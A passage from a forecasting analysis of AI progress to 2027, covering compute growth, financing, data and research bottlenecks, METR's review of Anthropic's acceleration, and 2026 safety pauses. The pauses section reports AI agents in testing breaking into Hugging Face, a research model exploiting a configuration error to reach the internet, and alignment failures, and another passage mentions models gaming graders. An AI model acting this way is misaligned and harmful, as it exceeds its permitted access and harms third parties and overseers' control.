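Later results cast doubt on that assumption. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, with the multiplier of 0.89, the horizon would double in just under seven months, almost exactly METR's original trend. For the horizon to double every four months, compute would have to grow more than tenfold a year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold. Even if each dollar bought 1.5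 times as much compute every year, Anthropic's compute would grow sixfold a year, enough for a doubling time of a little over five months. METR's November study also found that faster compute growth did not cause Anthropic's acceleration.

This doesn't show that software progress could continue without more chips. Companies may have moved compute from less productive uses into reinforcement learning, a gain they can make only once. The AI agents that now help with research also need chips.

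Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, found the compute objection unconvincing. Much depends on whether the most important improvements show up in small models as well as large ones, which Josephson calls a key crux in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. If they do, a company can find them with the chips it already has, but researchers must wait for the hardware to find any that appear only in very large training runs.

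How long a pause in compute growth would delay powerful AI depends on whether algorithms keep improving. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and at least 3 times from algorithms, for a total of about 11 times. If the amount of compute stopped growing for a year but algorithms kept improving threefold, effective compute would still grow at about 45% of its usual rate, measured in doublings, so the delay would be around six and a half months. If algorithmic progress also stopped, as it eventually does in the compute-only model, the delay would approach a full year.

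### Longer lead times for larger clusters

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that compute growth would soon slow because larger projects take longer. They expect investors to increase spending perhaps tenfold at a time, rather than a thousandfold at once, and to see what the resulting product earns before deciding whether to continue. They estimate that each tenfold increase lengthens the wait for those results by about a year, though later in the piece they give a figure of eight months.

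OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. Extrapolating that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expected one around 2035 after accounting for longer lead times. The table lists their lead times and adds them to today's date to show when a project started now would be ready.

| Project | Approximate investment | Lead time | Ready if started in December 2026 |
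|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year | Mid-2027 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | December 2027 to December 2028 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | December 2028 to December 2029 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | December 2030 to December 2031 |

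Companies can sometimes build data centres much faster than usual. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, a project that would normally take one to two years. Edelman and Ho also noted that laboratories could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their existing compute.

So far the largest companies have not slowed as predicted. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending has grown faster than the 2.2-fold rate that Edelman and Ho started from, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI found. But worldwide, new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

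### Chips, power and buildings at the end of 2026

Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But the leading companies can grow faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, they would use about 36% by the end of 2027, or 51% if the world's grew only 2.5-fold a year. Either way, they could still increase their share, though at a high price. Epoch AI expects this to stop being possible within a few years, after which growing fourfold annually would require world spending to more than double every year.

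Part of the hardware for 2027 is already under contract. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips for Anthropic. The first racks are being installed, and the investors should have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. Epoch AI also reports that Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. If suppliers miss their delivery dates, a shortage of chips, or of the fast memory beside each processor, could still limit compute in 2027. A shortage of factories is mostly a problem for 2029 and later, since a factory upgrade begun now would not finish until the end of 2028.

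A large data centre due to open in 2027 also needs approval for its grid connection well before then. If a state such as Texas stops approving new connections, it mainly affects sites that would open in 2028 or later. Power can still delay the 2027 forecasts if a promised connection comes late or a regulator suspends approvals for projects already under construction. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and internally forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack are spreading about 1.4 gigawatts over five sites, each with a developer who already controls scarce inputs such as a large power connection.

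Late buildings are the most immediate physical risk. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft lowered its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, or about 3%, because other companies were late in delivering capacity. When compute is growing fast, such a shortfall delays research less than it might seem. If a company's compute quadruples every year, having a tenth less than planned puts it about a month behind. It would fall six months behind only if half were missing.

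Computing capacity that arrives late in 2027 can contribute little to training a large model due that year. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and that the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. A nine-month run must start by the end of March to finish that year. Chips that arrive in the autumn can still help with shorter runs, experiments and inference.

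### How expecting a delay can reduce compute

In the same February interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei explained why Anthropic did not buy as much compute as his forecasts seemed to justify. Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Since data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, Anthropic would have to commit to the compute for late 2027 long before it knew whether revenue would grow that much.

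Amodei said that if Anthropic committed to spending $1 trillion a year on compute and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. If its revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, it would earn $250 billion and owe $1 trillion. He said a company would likewise go bankrupt if it bought enough compute for a "country of geniuses" in mid-2027 and powerful AI didn't arrive until mid-2028.

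Amodei also distinguishes between when powerful AI arrives and when it brings in revenue. Trillions in revenue might follow powerful AI by one or two years, or conceivably five, according to Ma (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*. A developer can therefore be confident in its technical forecast and still buy compute cautiously.

As a result, expecting a delay can help cause one. A company that thinks revenue may come a year late orders less compute. If the technology turns out to be on time, the company then has less compute for research and may reach the milestone later. A forecaster who treats compute growth and the expected date as independent will miss this effect. The effect also works in the other direction, since a company that expects fast progress orders more compute.

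In early 2026, buying too little compute proved to be a worse mistake than buying too much. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May. Anthropic was so short of compute that it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one xAI data centre and part of another. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, thought that Anthropic would probably suffer for having underestimated demand. By December, investors were worried that OpenAI had overestimated it.

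### Spending plans and the fall in AI shares

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and planned $720–740 billion for the whole year, according to Fitzgerald. Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, intends to spend significantly more in 2027. Bank of America estimates that spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they would generate, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

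The companies therefore depend more on outside money. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative cash flow in the third quarter, and that the four companies lost $900 billion in market value the day after several of them published results. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares, and Meta is considering $95 billion. The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings* (2026) quotes a fund manager who said investors had "absolutely no patience right now for higher capex".

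The falls continued in November. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares lost more than 29% between the end of October and 20 November despite strong results. Part of that drop was specific to Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, left on 12 November. His return on 23 November set off a record rally, but the shares had lost much of that gain two days later, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. Rising interest rates and proposed tariffs also worried investors.

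On 4 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was falling behind its revenue targets. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late November, nearly 20% below the target for the quarter, and had hardly grown since September, according to the summary in *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026). OpenAI doesn't publish its revenue, so these figures come from unnamed sources. Shares in CoreWeave, an indebted company that rents computing power to OpenAI, fell 12%, and Oracle's fell 9%. Nvidia's fell about 8%, partly because of a separate report that it might delay a regulatory filing, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose 4%, which suggests investors were more worried about OpenAI than about overall demand for AI.

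Existing chips keep running when share prices fall, so a fall delays progress only if companies can no longer pay for new ones. In August, Epoch AI thought that was unlikely in the near term. Lenders had provided nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's expansion, much of it before its revenue rose sharply. Broadcom promised to cover losses on most of the money for the TPU deal if Anthropic stopped paying, but investors lent $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Google supports the data-centre loans in a similar way.

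Epoch AI wrote this before the autumn sell-off, and such promises are least reliable when customers and suppliers are in trouble at the same time. Broadcom's own shares fell nearly 8% on 4 December. Still, much of the money for 2027 is already committed, so higher borrowing costs would mainly reduce what companies can order for 2028 and later. The risk is more immediate at OpenAI, which could cut training and experiments within months if its revenue stays flat while bills arrive for compute it has already ordered. The big cloud companies' spending plans date from October, before most of these events, and their next results will be a better test than share prices.

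### A crisis over Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan. A blockade or war there could stop most of the supply for a long time, since a new advanced factory takes four to five years to build. A forecast should include this as a small chance of a delay lasting years. Averaging it into a short delay in every scenario would be misleading, because most scenarios would have no delay from this cause.

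Chips already in data centres would keep working. Epoch AI assumes chips take one or two quarters to go from sale to use, so installed compute might keep growing for three to six months after deliveries stopped. Leading AI companies could then outbid other users for existing chips. If a crisis began in the summer of 2027, the loss of new chips would therefore have little effect on what these companies could do by December, although a financial crash or a war might stop their work in other ways.

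The low probability of such a crisis also limits its effect on the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a crisis is 2% a year and that a crisis always prevents powerful AI from arriving by the forecast date. A 40% forecast for the end of 2027 would drop to about 39%. Over the nine years to the end of 2035, the chance of at least one crisis would be about 17%, which would lower a 90% forecast to 75%.

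## Delays from data and research ideas, and the speed-up from AI research

A company that receives every chip it ordered can still fall behind if it runs out of training data or ideas worth testing. AI that helps with research speeds up development, as METR found at Anthropic. Forecasters therefore have to weigh possible shortages against a speed-up that may already be under way.

### Text for pretraining

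In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. By a common rule of thumb, developers get the most out of their compute by enlarging the model and the collection in the same proportion, so four times as much compute calls for about twice as much text. If a company already uses a quarter of the good text it can get, and its training compute grows fourfold a year, it will need half of that text in a year and all of it in two.

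A data shortage would appear first in the company's own training records. Each increase in compute would reduce prediction errors by less than the earlier trend implied, and a larger model would perform little better than a smaller one trained on the same documents. Outsiders would notice later, when much more expensive models turned out only slightly better. They still couldn't be sure of the cause, since a lack of research ideas could have the same effect.

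Companies that run short of training text can repeat documents a few times, license private archives, transcribe recordings or have models write new text. Most of these options should take months rather than years, because they depend on purchases and processing, not on a discovery. Getting a model to learn more from each document requires research, so it is harder to predict how long that will take.

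The date when the text runs out also matters for a forecast about 2027. Most of the text for a nine-month training run that finishes in 2027 must exist by the end of March. If a company used up its supply in the summer of 2027, the shortage would mainly affect its 2028 models.

### Tasks with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This works best where checking is easy and reliable, such as for code, which a programmer can write tests for, and formal mathematical proofs, which software can check.

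These tasks become less useful for training as models improve, because the model learns from the difference between good and bad attempts. If it makes eight attempts at a task and succeeds half the time, the chance that the eight include both successes and failures is 99%. If it succeeds 99% of the time, that chance is only 8%. The model also learns nothing from a task it always fails. The company therefore needs a steady supply of tasks that the model completes only some of the time. As those tasks grow from hours of work to weeks, each one takes longer to write, run and check.

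In a shortage, skills that are easy to check would keep improving while others stalled. Greenblatt's estimates from the spring already showed roughly this pattern, with much longer horizons on easily checked software than on ordinary engineering tasks. This doesn't prove a shortage, since clearly specified tasks may simply be easier. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown from limits on reinforcement learning's share of compute. That slowdown would affect the easily checked skills too, so the two causes should produce different patterns in the data.

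Replacements will take longer in some fields than in others. For software, models can write many of the new tasks and tests themselves, perhaps within weeks. For essays or advice, a company can have another model grade the answers against a list of criteria, but the model in training may learn to get higher grades without doing better work. Checking an answer in biology may require an experiment that takes months, and checking a business strategy may take years. A shortage of checkable tasks would therefore delay TED-AI, which needs expertise in virtually every field, more than the Automated Coder.

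### Research ideas and research taste

Research taste largely determines how much a company learns from its experiments. Suppose 5% of plausible ideas work and a team can test 40 a month. If it picks ideas at random, it finds two that work each month on average. A team whose picks are twice as likely to work finds four, as many as the first team would find with twice the compute.

If research taste is scarce, the number of experiments will rise while the number of useful results stays about the same. One reader of Kwa's note on coding agents described something similar in product development, where teams test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. If good ideas themselves become rare, even researchers with excellent taste will need more and more experiments for each gain, and the compute needed to reach a fixed score will fall more slowly every year.

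If large breakthroughs happen roughly once a decade, as Greenblatt thought, the chance of at least one in the 13 months to the end of 2027 is about 10%, and the median wait is about seven years. If progress came to depend on such a breakthrough, the delay could be much longer than a delay caused by a lack of text or tasks. AI with good research taste might find the breakthrough sooner, though nobody yet knows by how much.

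### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of the evidence that would reveal these shortages is inside the companies. METR examined some of it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

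METR saw internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of how efficiently Anthropic's models use compute and data. It also saw results from three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data.

METR wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute. Other inputs would probably have to grow very fast to offset these limits.

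The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR wrote that Anthropic's models had improved as much in the past year as they had between October 2023 and October 2025.

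Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The table converts these estimates into how long Anthropic would need to make the progress that used to take a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the old rate | Time for a year of old progress |
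|---|---|---|
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 times | 6.3 months |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 8 to 4.3 months |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 10.9 to 4.1 months |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times | 8.6 months |
| Figures that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times | 9.2 to 4 months |

The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 partly reflects a poor baseline. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. Naam favours something like the first explanation and thinks much of the public acceleration was Anthropic catching up with the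 leaders. If so, Anthropic may not keep improving at that rate once it leads.

Forecasts also depend on whether progress jumped once or became permanently faster. A single jump worth six months of progress brings a milestone six months closer, while a doubled rate halves the remaining wait. The early public data showed little sign of either. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above METR's trend at 50% success and on or slightly below it at 80%.

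Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out this reading. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the unreleased models are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Forecasters who rely on released models may therefore notice a change of pace months late.

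### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72), and everything else alone would have made it about 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

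METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of those causes. But training compute is only part of what a company spends on research. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. If money and staff explain more than METR thinks, Anthropic would have to keep increasing both quickly to maintain its present pace.

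The staff's own estimates don't help much. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls behind the twelvefold productivity figure very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had raised similar objections in May to a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

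Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals can produce a much smaller gain overall. If AI made 52% of research work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would be 1.9 times faster. Even if that 52% took no time, the overall speed-up would be only 2.1 times.

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa examines what would happen if the rest of the work were a strict bottleneck, so that each research result needed fixed amounts of code and other work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and produce twice as many results, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that the ratio of code to other work isn't so strictly fixed, that the other work took much less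 than half of their time, or that a lot of the new code adds little.

A more flexible assumption, common in economics, is that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. If code contributes half the value of research, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If it contributes a third, output doubles. This is a researcher's output, and capabilities may not improve at the same rate if ideas are getting harder to find.

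### What METR found about bottlenecks

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. That period covers most of 2027, and the data METR saw included several of the measures that would reveal a shortage. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it said it was not confident in this conclusion.

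METR's failure to find a coming shortage should reassure a forecaster more if METR was likely to notice one. Suppose a forecaster gave a serious shortage within the year a 30% chance, and METR would spot half of all such shortages in advance and never raise a false alarm. If METR found none, the chance would fall to about 18%. If METR would spot 80% of them, it would fall to 8%. METR has repeatedly changed its mind, which suggests that the more cautious assumption of 50% is better.

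The finding also covers only one company, and only progress that METR could measure. AECI consists largely of tasks with verifiable answers, so a company could run short of ways to train judgement while the index kept rising. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, for reasons that include this focus, non-AI causes and an unusually low growth rate before October 2025. It says it may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seemed to have increased further recently, automating more research tasks could add to the speed-up, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

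### The redacted evidence

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence from the full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and which findings depended on it. METR wrote that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret some of the evidence.

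Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who replied to METR, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued in his post, which ETV Bharat reprinted, that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster". He promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including an assessment of the company against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments.

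Redactions had already limited what the public learned from Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, but more likely that it was lower. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

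METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but a reader who took "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.5 would have expected a year of progress at the old pace to take eight months instead of about six.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zvi reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that from her reading of the November report and Anthropic's policy, it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

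### The feedback loop in numbers

AI that speeds up research helps produce better AI, which may speed up research further. Suppose a milestone needs another 24 months of work at the old rate. At a constant 1.9 times that rate, it takes 12.6 months, so a team that started at the beginning of December 2026 would finish just before the end of 2027.

If the work has four equal parts that would each take six months at the old rate, and the speed-up grows by 25% after each part, they take 3.2, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.6 months, or 9.3 months in total. The speed-up could instead shrink if the remaining problems get harder faster than AI gets more useful. The table gives the total time under several assumptions, none of them from a published forecast.

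| Change in the speed-up after each part | Starting at 1.3 times | Starting at 1.9 times | Starting at 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 15% | 24 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| Stays the same | 18 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| Rises by 25% | 14 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Rises by 50% | 11 months | 8 months | 5 months |

None of the three starting values would surprise METR. With a speed-up of 1.3, the milestone is reached before the end of 2027 only in the bottom row, while a speed-up of 3 is enough in every row. A forecast that depends on the loop is therefore very sensitive to the loop's strength, which nobody outside Anthropic can measure well.

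The loop also changes how much different kinds of delay matter. If the speed-up grows by 25% after each part and the target turns out to need another six months of work at the old rate, arrival is delayed by only 1.3 months, because by then research is moving 4.6 times as fast. A three-month halt to all research still delays arrival by three months. If an obstacle cuts the pace by a fifth throughout, the total time rises from 9.3 to 11.7 months.

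There is little direct evidence of how fast the speed-up is growing. Redwood Research estimated that AI had made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic before the announcement of Mythos. Engineering is only part of research, so the effect on overall progress was presumably smaller. In the autumn, Anthropic's published estimates of its acceleration rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7, and then METR estimated 1.9. But these estimates used different data, and part of the rise came from adding new models, so they don't form a growth trend.

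Forecasters who combine METR's two kinds of result can also count part of the acceleration twice. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If that holds for Anthropic's index, progress at 1.9 times the old rate would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 3.7 months and a four-month one to 2.1. But the four-month estimate may already include models from after October 2025, in which case it already reflects some of the acceleration that dividing by 1.9 is meant to add.

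### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI research could in principle keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of its software doubles the amount of research it does each month. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research effort as the one before, but AI does the research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long.

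If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. Below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than AI can make up for it, and progress slows. Above 1, every doubling is quicker than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the totals are:

| Value of *r* | Change in time per doubling | Two doublings | Five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 13.1 months | 44 months |
| 1 | None | 12 months | 30 months |
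| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 11.2 months | 23 months |

If *r* stayed at 1.25, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 46 months, which is impossible. At some point the software would approach a physical limit, or the research would need more chips, and *r* would fall.

Whitfill and colleagues used a value of 0.95 for a similar ratio at OpenAI, just below 1, the level at which the loop sustains itself. Their ratio describes the returns to experimental compute, so it can't simply be used as *r*. And if 0.95 is even slightly too low, the true ratio could be above 1.

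Whether the loop sustains itself matters less for a 2027 forecast than the current speed-up does. Changing *r* from 0.8 to 1.25 saves only about two months over the first two doublings, but 21 months over five. The question therefore matters much more for how soon superintelligence would follow a Superhuman AI Researcher than for when that researcher arrives.

People also still do part of the work at Anthropic, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous AI work would soon contribute more. As long as people must do a tenth of the work unaided, research can go at most ten times as fast, however good the AI becomes.

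### Task lengths in real research work

Naam argues that AI is much less capable in actual research than these trends suggest. In September, OpenAI published monthly data from January to July on how often AI completed its staff's tasks, grouped by task length. When Google DeepMind released Gemini Argon, it published a similar chart covering a single period. In November, OpenAI added a longer series that used a revised method.

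From these charts, Naam calculated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's own figure is lower, but Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the AI's tools.

He compared these lengths with estimates that convert scores on Epoch's index into METR's time horizons. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI, which implies a benchmark horizon of almost nine hours, and 41 times too long for Google, which implies just over six. The *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. Todd, who founded the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, had used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful models could complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours.

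A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stays constant and horizons double every four months, AI can do real tasks of a given length about 20 months after it can do benchmark tasks of that length. Naam claims that the gap is growing. That would make the near forecasts even less likely, because the horizon on real tasks would double more slowly as well as start lower.

Going from 16 minutes to a working month at 80% success takes 9.3 doublings. Counting from the end of October 2026, they would be complete in mid-2028 if each doubling takes 2.1 months, late 2029 if it takes four, and spring 2032 if it takes seven, all of which are after 2027.

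Part of the gap comes from whose time the two measures use. METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert in the field may do the same task up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this and says that METR and the scenario's authors had warned of such a gap, but he objects that his gaps are much larger than tenfold. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gaps are 3.3-fold at OpenAI and 4.1-fold at Google. Greenblatt had estimated a two- to threefold gap for engineering tasks inside AI companies, so the new data may be only slightly worse than he expected. If experts are only three times faster, an 11-fold gap remains at OpenAI, equivalent to about 14 months at four months per doubling.

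Automating short tasks can also add up to a large speed-up. Suppose a researcher's work consists of 16-minute pieces, and AI successfully completes 80% of them. Describing each piece and checking the result takes the researcher four minutes, and redoing a failed piece takes the usual 16. The average piece then takes 7.2 minutes, so the work goes 2.2 times as fast. If only half the work can be split up this way, all the work together goes about 1.4 times as fast. Naam's horizons are therefore compatible with METR's finding that AI is mainly an assistant but accounts for most of the acceleration. They are harder to reconcile with a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, since that system would have to carry out long projects without human help.

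Growth from June to October may also look slow because researchers give better models harder and vaguer tasks of the same length, which can keep the success rate flat even though the models have improved. Naam's correction for ambiguous or unsolvable requests accounts for only part of this. OpenAI could test the explanation by giving each new model the same set of past research tasks. Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest, hasn't released comparable data on the length of real work tasks its models can complete.

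## Delays from pauses, regulation and slow adoption

A company that has enough chips, data and ideas can choose to stop work. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, and by the end of November the heads of both companies wanted limits that would also slow their rivals. How much a stop delays powerful AI depends on which work stops and which developers continue.

### The stops of 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model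 still in development, and would slow work on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models. OpenAI resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the resumption three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

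In late September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what Zvi calls alignment failures. The next day it released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced the cancelled model, came out on 17 November, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). That was about seven weeks after the cancellation and 17 to 47 days after the planned release, depending on which day in October OpenAI had intended.

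| Stop | Trigger | Scope | Length | End or latest news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Hugging Face attack; concern about Astra | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Over by 18 August |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | The same | One large reinforcement learning run | More than two weeks | Restarted 28 August |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Alignment and security concerns | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Disclosed 31 August |
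| OpenAI's September pause | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Ended 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment failures | Release of one model | Cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra released 17 November |
| Anthropic's next large model | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Planned start in January 2027 |

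The pauses disrupted OpenAI's research more than their official lengths suggest. On 18 August, many research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experiments. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research". The two pauses total 25 days, about a sixth of the period from June to October in which Naam found that the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew slowly. They may explain some of that slow growth, but probably not most of it.

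Amodei (2026) announced Anthropic's pretraining delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Outsiders cannot independently check the delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, only Anthropic's own documents record both the original date and the change. But Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining "for more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that there was some delay.

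### Why a six-week pause can cost less than six weeks

A pause of *n* weeks usually won't delay a milestone by exactly *n* weeks, because some of the work the milestone depends on continues during the pause, and the rest later resumes faster or slower than before.

Most pauses leave some useful work running. According to notes to Amodei's essay, summarized in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay, but by no means all of it. If progress continues at a third of its usual rate, a six-week pause sets the company back four weeks. Sometimes a pause causes no delay because the company is already waiting for something else. For example, if the next big run needs a data centre that opens in October, a two-week pause in August won't delay it as long as the team still finishes its preparations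 by then.

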